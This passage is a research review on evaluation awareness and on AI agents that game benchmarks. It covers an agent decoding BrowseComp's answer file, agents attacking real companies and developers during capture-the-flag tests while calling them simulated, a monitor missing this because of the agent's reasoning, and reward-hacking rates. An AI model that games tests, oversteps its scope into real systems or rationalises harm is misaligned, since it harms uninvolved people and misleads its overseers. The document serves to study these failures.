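Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could read only a small part themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their agents lying, but could not rule it out. The counts of motives are therefore less certain than the basic sequence of events, which the messages on the board also document.

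The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not test what it would have done with solvable tasks or an accurate description of the scorer. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on July 13, before agents compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. They received no payment other than free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

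OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and it chose most of the transcripts by searching for signs of the message board. The transcripts are good evidence of how agents behaved after finding the board, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent with an impossible task would look for one.

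## Recognising that a task is a test, and which test

The agents working on ExploitGym could look up the benchmark's published rules, but other agents have only the question itself to work from. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic described two runs in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 came to suspect that a research question was a test item, identified the test, and decoded the published answers.

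### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

A BrowseComp question describes something obscure through specific details, so the answer is hard to find on the web but easy to check. Anthropic quotes one search query for the exact date in October 2006 of an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post. The query also mentions an anxiety attack while watching *The Ring*. Hardly anyone would need to know this, so an agent has some reason to wonder why someone is asking.

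Anthropic gave all 1,266 questions to a team of agents and found 11 answers that came from benchmark material. Nine were ordinary leaks, in which the agents came across the answer in a public source such as a paper or blog post.

In the other two cases, ordinary searches failed for a long time. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one of these runs used about 40.5 million tokens on a single question, 38 times the median. According to *Eval Awareness*, the agent spent roughly the first 30 million searching, following dead ends and rephrasing its queries. It then began to reason about where such an oddly specific question could have come from.

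It first added phrases such as "puzzle question" and "trivia question" to its searches, and later "AI benchmark question". It then compared its question with the public questions of GAIA, another test for AI assistants, and ruled GAIA out after finding no match in 122 of the 165. This was good evidence but not proof, since 43 questions remained unchecked. Next it considered other tests it knew of, including SimpleQA, FRAMES, WebArena and BrowseComp, and sent sub-agents to find out how BrowseComp stores its answers.

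The Decoder describes the last stage. BrowseComp's answers are in an encoded file, and the test's public code contains the key. The agent found the code and wrote its own program to decode the file. When its web tool could not open the file, it found another copy and decoded all 1,266 entries. Its own question was among them, which confirmed its guess about which test it was taking and gave it the answer.

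Benchmark material supplied the answers to 11 of 1,266 questions (0.87%) in the team set-up and 3 (0.24%) in the single-agent set-up. Only two of the 11 team cases involved identifying the test, so the team rate mostly measures ordinary leaks. A team searches more, so it probably has more chances to come across leaked answers. But with only 14 cases, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time if the two set-ups were equally likely to draw answers from benchmark material.

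Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. The agents still got eight right, so the corrected team score was only slightly lower, at 86.57% instead of 86.81%.

*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* calls this the first known case of an AI hacking a benchmark through deduction. "Hacking" overstates it, because the agent read a public program and followed the same steps rather than breaking a cipher. The encoding keeps plain-text answers out of search results and training data, and the key is public because anyone who runs the test needs it.

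The agent got to that program without being told that it was in a test, let alone which one. It treated its own failure and the style of the question as evidence about who was asking, and combined this evidence with what it remembered about published benchmarks. Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 environment had leaked the game's name, but here the agent worked out the name of the test by itself.

Agents can also leave clues for one another on the open web. Anthropic noticed that some shopping sites turn every search query into a lasting page, even when no product matches. A later agent that finds such a page could infer that somebody has already searched for the same obscure thing.

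### Benchmark format and the fact of testing

Two runs show that a model can identify a test, but they don't show how well models do this in general. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), the usual starting point on that question, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives that study's result as an AUC of about 0.83 for the models and about 0.92 for people. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

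However, a model could score well on this task without recognising that it is being tested. Benchmark questions often come with four lettered options, and people chatting with an assistant rarely write that way. A classifier that detects only the lettered options would separate benchmark questions from chat messages quite well.

Recognising a test question is also different from believing that one is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scores these as two separate beliefs. If a student pastes in an exam question for help with homework, a model should conclude that the question comes from an exam, but not that somebody is testing the model.

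Devbunova separated format from purpose by making four sets of prompts: test questions and real requests, each in a benchmark format and in a casual one. Another model rewrote real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to fill the missing combination. She then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Llama 3.1 8B. This table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as a test:

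| Prompts | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test questions, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was trained on benchmark questions and casual chats, as in most earlier work, and it had clearly learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting real requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark structure, barely changed its output. Devbunova matched prompt lengths across the two training sets, so length doesn't explain the result either.

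The second probe's results are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the casual test questions were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and the probe may have learned that dataset's style. The experiment shows that the usual probes don't distinguish format from testing, but it doesn't establish that the model represents being tested separately from format.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whether chat transcripts from Needham's collection came from tests. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with a reported human baseline of 0.819, and 24 of the 37 beat chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07. Letting a model reason before it answered made no reliable difference.

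They then gave 32 models Devbunova's four sets of prompts, and the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both no better than guessing. Among prompts in benchmark format, both models correctly identified more than 90% of the test questions but almost none of the real requests. A model's score on the chat transcripts did not predict its score on the four sets, so a single "awareness" score can be misleading.

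A model can reasonably judge by format, because multiple-choice questions are much more common in tests than in ordinary use. But rewriting a benchmark in a casual style may remove this clue, and the model may mistake an ordinary request for a test if the user writes like an examiner.

### Changes with model size

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. A larger model sorted the explanations into four kinds: the format of the prompt, artificial details such as made-up websites, recognition of a known benchmark, and reasoning about why someone would ask the question.

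In models below 5 billion parameters, format and artificial details made up more than 90% of the reasons for judging a task to be a test. In the two largest models, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, they fell to about 60%, while recognising a benchmark and reasoning about its purpose rose to about 35%. Opus 4.6 did both on BrowseComp.

Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so they also estimated how much each token of the prompt contributed to the verdict. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model using more of the prompt, but the comparison covers only two models.

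The shift also does not mean that larger models are good at telling format from purpose. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are not much smaller than Singh and Chaudhary's largest models, and both fell to chance level in Nayan and colleagues' test. A model can start to mention purpose in its explanations well before it can recognise a test whose format suggests it is not one. None of these experiments included a model close to Opus 4.6 in ability.

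A model's statements are a poor guide to what it represents internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate benchmark prompts from real chats in six open models, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it suspected a test. The correlation between the internal signal and stated suspicion never exceeded 0.19. The probes may have picked up some differences in format, so the internal signal isn't necessarily suspicion. But an evaluator who counts only stated suspicions could miss many cases in which a model has recognised a test.

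### Test cues and refusals

Suspecting a test matters most if it changes what the model does. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured this by adding short notes to the same requests. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, and collected 47,880 responses. These are the changes in the refusal rate, in percentage points, compared with no note:

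| Note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Logging to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Logging and review by a safety team | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Configuration tag for a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Plain statement that this is a scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The configuration tag is the closest of these to an incidental artifact, because a harness could easily leave something similar in a prompt. The tag was written for a machine rather than for the model, and it had about two-thirds of the effect of the plain statement. However, it explicitly labels the task as a safety evaluation, so the model doesn't have to infer that. A suggestive folder name would probably have less effect.

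The first two notes separate monitoring from testing. According to both notes, somebody is keeping the model's responses, but the second also mentions a safety team, and this addition alone raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points. Neither note contains the word "test" or "evaluation", so evaluators can't assume that a prompt is neutral just because it lacks those words.

All four models in this study became more cautious, but other models do not always do so. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a single-author analysis of 32,170 runs, reports that a notice of review by safety researchers raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 22 percentage points but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's by 34. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison.

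One possible explanation is that models interpret the purpose of a test differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini in three environments that tempt an agent to act unethically, for instance by falsifying patient records before an audit. Gemini behaved better than usual when its reasoning described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described a puzzle or a simulation. It often called the scenario a "CTF", or capture-the-flag test, where unconventional solutions are welcome.

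The team notes that this is a correlation and that it has no direct evidence the belief caused the behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than a test of its limits. An agent that correctly recognises a test can therefore still misjudge what the evaluator wants, as the ExploitGym agents did with their scorer.

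### Details that give agentic tests away

An agentic task gives a model many more details to notice than a single question does. No study seems to have removed these details strictly one at a time, but several studies from 2026 changed groups of them. Most of these studies used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer while the model under test tries to do the task.

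In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguished the task from the environment around it. They simulated ordinary tasks from AISI's own work, using a copy of the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When shown a simulated session beside a real one, the best of the three Claude models they tested identified the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the same set-up was used for scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could tell the simulated sessions from real ones, and in their reasoning they often mentioned the unusually high stakes.

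The models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The rates for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. These rates include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge, Sonnet 4.5, pairs of sessions, one simulated and one real, and counted how often it picked the simulated one as more realistic. This "realism win rate" would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. In debugging tasks with an impossible test, the rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised it to 32.8%.

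The judge's explanations suggest which details mattered. With the real material, the judge cited sessions being "too clean" much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a complicated environment was harder for the auditor to track. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the tasks at about the same rate in the more realistic version.

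Realistic surroundings did little to make an implausible task convincing. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real material. Making the scenario more believable raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. Sonnet 4.5 was also suspicious of real conversations in which users had asked for something harmful, so dramatic events make a session look like a test even when it isn't one.

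Newer models seem to notice more often that a task is a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran each model inside its developer's real coding harness and simulated only the user and the tool results. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The models did not voice suspicion less often in the real harness.

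Before each step, a copy of the model under test criticised the auditor's draft messages and tool results and chose the most realistic rewritten version. When this process was added to the real harness, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion that it was being tested fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The content of the simulation therefore seems to provoke more suspicion than the harness does. However, some of the drop may have occurred because the rewriting also made the scenarios less blunt and moved them away from what the auditor was supposed to test.

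Ahlqvist and colleagues also started simulations with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, so that the simulated and real tasks were the same. Neither method alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to a win rate of 20%. These models were still detecting differences that came from neither the task nor the harness, though the comparison does not show what those differences were.

A judge who knows that one of two sessions is a test looks for clues that an agent busy with a task might ignore. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) removed suggestive wording from routine tool tasks. One model never referred to a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and another did in 37 of 44,240.

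Some details seem to make models suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that an implausible task made open models suspicious, while the realism of the scenario mattered less. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the suspicion, even in capable models. This comes closest to removing a single cue, though the evaluators had written that instruction themselves.

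Where a hint appears may also affect whether a model treats a task as a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with hints about somebody's preferences. The models treated the task as an evaluation in 2.7% of cases when the hint was in the user's message, and in 0.9% when it was in a tool's output.

An obstacle can also make an agent suspicious. In the 1,680 runs of *Instrumental Choices* (2026), the clear cases were concentrated in runs where Gemini Pro found the permitted route blocked. Opus 4.6 began to suspect a test only after its ordinary searches had failed, and the agent in the jq task inferred that a fix existed when it couldn't reproduce the bug. But blocked routes are common in ordinary work, so on their own they are weak evidence of a test.

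Given the same details, one model can be much more likely than another to suspect a test. In the workplace dilemmas of *Trilemma* (2026), two DeepSeek models suspected an evaluation in 68% to 74% of their roles, while each of the other five open models did so in at most a fifth. Checking a scenario's realism with one model therefore reveals little about whether another will suspect a test. In the same study, agents that suspected a test deceived others about as often as those that did not.

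## Judging whether a setting is real or simulated

A model that mistakes an ordinary task for a test may behave unnaturally. If it mistakes real systems for part of a test, it can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines how the agents interpreted signs that their surroundings were real.

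All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. None of the prompts listed the systems an agent was allowed to attack, so the agents had to judge whether a machine belonged to the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all owned by security companies that check new packages, and the agent used credentials from one of those machines to enter a company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 each broke into systems unrelated to their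 tasks.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 observed that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those of the real internet, and it reasoned that publishing the package would then be a real attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) quotes it as calling this "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". In its next step, it rejected this conclusion because it did not recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and took the correct 2026 date on the systems as proof that somebody had staged them. A model's training data ends some time before people use it, so the true date may often look wrong to it.

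Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate instances of the model each tool output from the run in isolation. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the agent's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It didn't address whether the output was real in 27% of its actions, and described it as part of a simulation in 72%. For example, when security scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

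Some gap is reasonable because the two situations differ. The separate instances were asked a direct question, while the agent wasn't asked anything. They also had no earlier context, and an agent that has read that it has no internet access should be slower to call something real. But the agent was silent in only 27% of cases. In most cases it took a position, which was usually wrong.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. At about action 70, shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in around 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400, even though the agent had seen much more of the real internet by then. It rose to about 40% after the harness replaced the long history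 with a summary for the second time. This suggests that the history was affecting the answers, though the figure fell after the first such summary.

When the agent admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the agent withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

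A 5% chance should have been enough to stop it. Suppose completing the exercise is worth B if the target is simulated, and the attack does harm H if the target is real. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if:

0.95 × B > 0.05 × H, or H < 19 × B

At a 5% chance that the setting was real, the attack was justified only if breaking into strangers' computers does less than 19 times as much harm as capturing one flag does good. The harm is surely greater than that. At 1%, the limit would be 99 times, which is still hard to defend. The agent's estimate was wrong, and its decision was poor even by that estimate.

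### Replaying the decision with different evidence

Anthropic used *resampling* to test how much the evidence affected the agent's behavior. The researchers went back to a point in the transcript, edited what the agent had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. They did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was exploring which services it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Some edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, and others added signs of a fake one.

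At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the agent wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of the replays, whichever version it saw. At action 58, that rate stayed between about 74% and 89%. In one replay, the agent said the package index looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

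The rise to 88% probably overstates how much the agent's belief changed, because "might be real" covers anything from a passing hedge to near certainty. When Anthropic combined the two points and asked afterwards about effects on real people or systems, the agent acknowledged such effects in 17% of the replays with added signs of reality and 10% of the unedited ones, a difference within the margin of error. The added signs may therefore have changed what the agent mentioned more than what it believed.

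Anthropic then added one line identifying the server as a live host on the public internet, not a replica. With this line, the agent never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Mythos 5 could therefore act on the fact that a target was real if the environment contained an explicit statement that it was. Real systems rarely include such a statement, because their operators don't expect visitors to doubt that the system is real.

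These percentages are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the behavior occurs. Language models classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff could check only some of them. The percentages also depend heavily on how the behavior is defined. In a different experiment, which started from action 67 and used a different measure from the one that gave 45%, Mythos 5 went ahead on its next turn about 77% of the time.

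### A replica of the whole internet

The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but put more effort into checking whether its setting was real. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It then used about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real.

The results seemed to conflict. A certificate authority's fingerprint matched the one the genuine authority publishes. But a well-known public file store was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the agent considered far too fast for a real connection through its proxy. The agent concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. This is another of the few reported cases of an agent interpreting timing without being asked, and here the timing misled it.

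The agent's own reasoning took 31% of the evidence to indicate a real system and 38% a simulated one, and called 24% ambiguous. Separate instances of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to indicate a real system. The agent seems to have been less biased than Mythos 5, but the comparison is loose because these figures cover only the period when the agent was actively considering the question. The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays, so it was not a fluke.

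The agent then scanned neighboring addresses, assumed the machines it found were other competitors' targets, and broke into one. Several hundred actions after its tests, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped the attack.

In July, Anthropic had cited this as a sign that newer models might respond better, but the replays are much less encouraging. The agent stopped within ten actions of recognising the company in only 5.5% of them. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic started the agent's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

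A 5.5% chance could still add up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions gave the agent a fresh and independent chance to stop, the probability that it stopped within twelve stretches would be:

1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49%

By this calculation, the agent would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 further actions. But the chances may not be independent. An agent that has explained away one clue may explain away the next in the same way, and could then continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these accounts is closer to the truth.

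Having no acceptable way to give up also seems to have affected the agent's behavior. When Anthropic edited the instructions to let the agent end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay that started when its target had disappeared, and within ten turns in 40% of replays that started when it was testing the internet. Without that option, clear evidence that systems were real kept the agent from attacking them, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

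### A real target assumed to be in scope

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real. After failing for most of its run to break into the intended application, it searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real one. It answered yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system.

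The agent reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it shared the target's name and was reachable from the exercise network, but both were accidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a very similar case that Irregular found with OpenAI's models, so names that look invented are evidently sometimes already in use. Opus 4.7 also came across user accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. An agent could easily take such an account as further evidence that the site belongs to a capture-the-flag test.

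When asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to a real, unrelated company. It attacked even though, by its own estimate, there was a one in four chance that the company had nothing to do with the test. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or who had given permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that nobody had.

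This table shows how often the agent acted against the real site after different edits to the transcript:

| Edit | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

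The percentages are consistent with about 48 replays per row, so the small difference between the first two rows means little. Evidence about permission had a large effect, but more evidence that the company was real had no clear effect, as one would expect if the agent already believed it was real.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake without ever describing its environment as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning steps, it treated the systems it attacked as exercise infrastructure. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness blocked that attempt, and seven later attempts to abort also failed. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

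### Why the agents got it wrong

Some of the evidence was ambiguous. Test ranges imitate real systems, so a convincing login page has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change an agent's mind. Weak clues can still add up. Suppose the prompt leaves an agent thinking there is only a 1% chance that it is on the real internet, and it then finds ten clues, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the clues are independent:

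posterior odds = (1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3, or a probability of about 91%

If an unusually thorough simulation produced all ten clues, they are not independent and the true figure is lower. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the email providers, phone services, payment processors and working package index it had encountered were real, although the ambiguity was a good reason to check before publishing anything.

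The false statement about internet access was also partly to blame. In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. By the end of August its view had shifted, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and recklessness as the two main alignment failures, while acknowledging that the statement and the shared company name contributed. It advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

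In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now thinks the agents' reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated.

A separate incident suggests that an agent can act against real targets even without a mistaken belief about the network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in its capture-the-flag test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real", but the agent apparently still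 decided that the developers were part of the test.

Anthropic also suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started, and called this a momentum effect. To test it, the researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at different distances before a harmful action:

| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays that stopped |
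|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the agent's own work removed more than half of the effect. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Momentum could explain why the agent persisted for more than a thousand actions, but not why it chose the plan.

Different models also reacted differently to the same history. When Anthropic gave other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to action 67, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always declined to go ahead on the next turn, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. All three had the same false statement and evidence, so neither the statement nor the evidence can fully explain what Mythos 5 did. But a model may abandon a plan more readily if another model made it, and Opus 5 almost never backed down when it took over from the research model.

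The remaining explanation is something in Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That guess is reasonable given their past experience, but the model goes wrong when it decides that harmful actions are therefore acceptable. Anthropic had also left some environments that teach models to respect boundaries out of the released model's training. A version trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

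It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that its reasoning was biased. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the agent called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards this result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

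The bias affected monitoring too. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%, apparently because the transcript no longer included the agent's explanation that everything was simulated.

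Anthropic was investigating its own models, and its July conclusion was the better one for its reputation for developing safe models. It has since revised that conclusion to a less flattering one, published the Mythos 5 transcript, and agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation.

### Correct answers and continued attacks

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared what models say about a target with what they do to it. The researchers started from a summary of the AISI run, taken just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

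With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

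Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the other models for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude also keep such files, so the file doesn't indicate whether the maintainer was a human or an AI agent.

The experiments were simulations, so a model that noticed this would have been right to think that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it noticed too often. Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test, so its restraint is also hard to interpret.

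Even so, the same model with the same information could correctly identify a real person and then attack that person's project. Recognising what a clue means and acting accordingly appear to be separate abilities, and a model can have the first without reliably having the second. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the safety training behind the correct answers may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model whether a target is real is a poor way to predict whether it will attack.

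## How often agents do this and what changes the rate

Incidents show that agents can use information nobody meant to give them, but not how often they do it. To measure the rate, a researcher has to give many agents the same shortcuts on tasks they could also do honestly. Thaman built the Reward Hacking Benchmark, the source of the log-index case, to do this.

### Rates in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

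The benchmark has four families of tasks: training a predictive model from raw data, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which an agent gets either individually or in chains. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the answer, and separate rules search the record of commands and file accesses for exploits. A run can therefore count as both correct and an exploit.

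The rules recognise six kinds of exploit:

- leakage, which means taking the answer from metadata or other nearby information
- tampering with the code that measures the result
- sequence manipulation, the skipping of required steps
- satisfying a loose output check with almost empty content
- tailoring a solution to the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score

Thaman tested 13 models. The hard variants in this table require more honest work, for instance with two to ten times as much data:

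| Model | Tasks completed | Exploits, standard | Exploits, hard | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% | None on standard tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | None on standard tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% | Leakage |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% | Leakage |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% | Leakage |
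| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | Leakage, loose checks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | Skipped steps, loose checks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% | Leakage, visible tests |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% | Skipped steps, tampering |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% | Skipped steps, loose checks |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% | Skipped steps, tampering |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering, skipped steps |
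| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% | Skipped steps, tampering |

Leakage made up 24% of all exploits, second to sequence manipulation at 31%. It was the most common kind in the four models with low but non-zero exploit rates. The average exploit rate on standard tasks was about 4.6%, so leakage was the main exploit in about 1% of runs. Leaks may contribute more often, because the classification rules rank tampering and sequence manipulation above leakage when a run involves several kinds of exploit.

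The published confidence intervals are consistent with only about 275 observations per model. Even the two models that scored 0% could therefore have true rates of up to 1.3%, and the order of the low-rate models means little. Thaman's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in individual families are puzzling, because at this sample size a single exploit in one family would give a rate above 1%.

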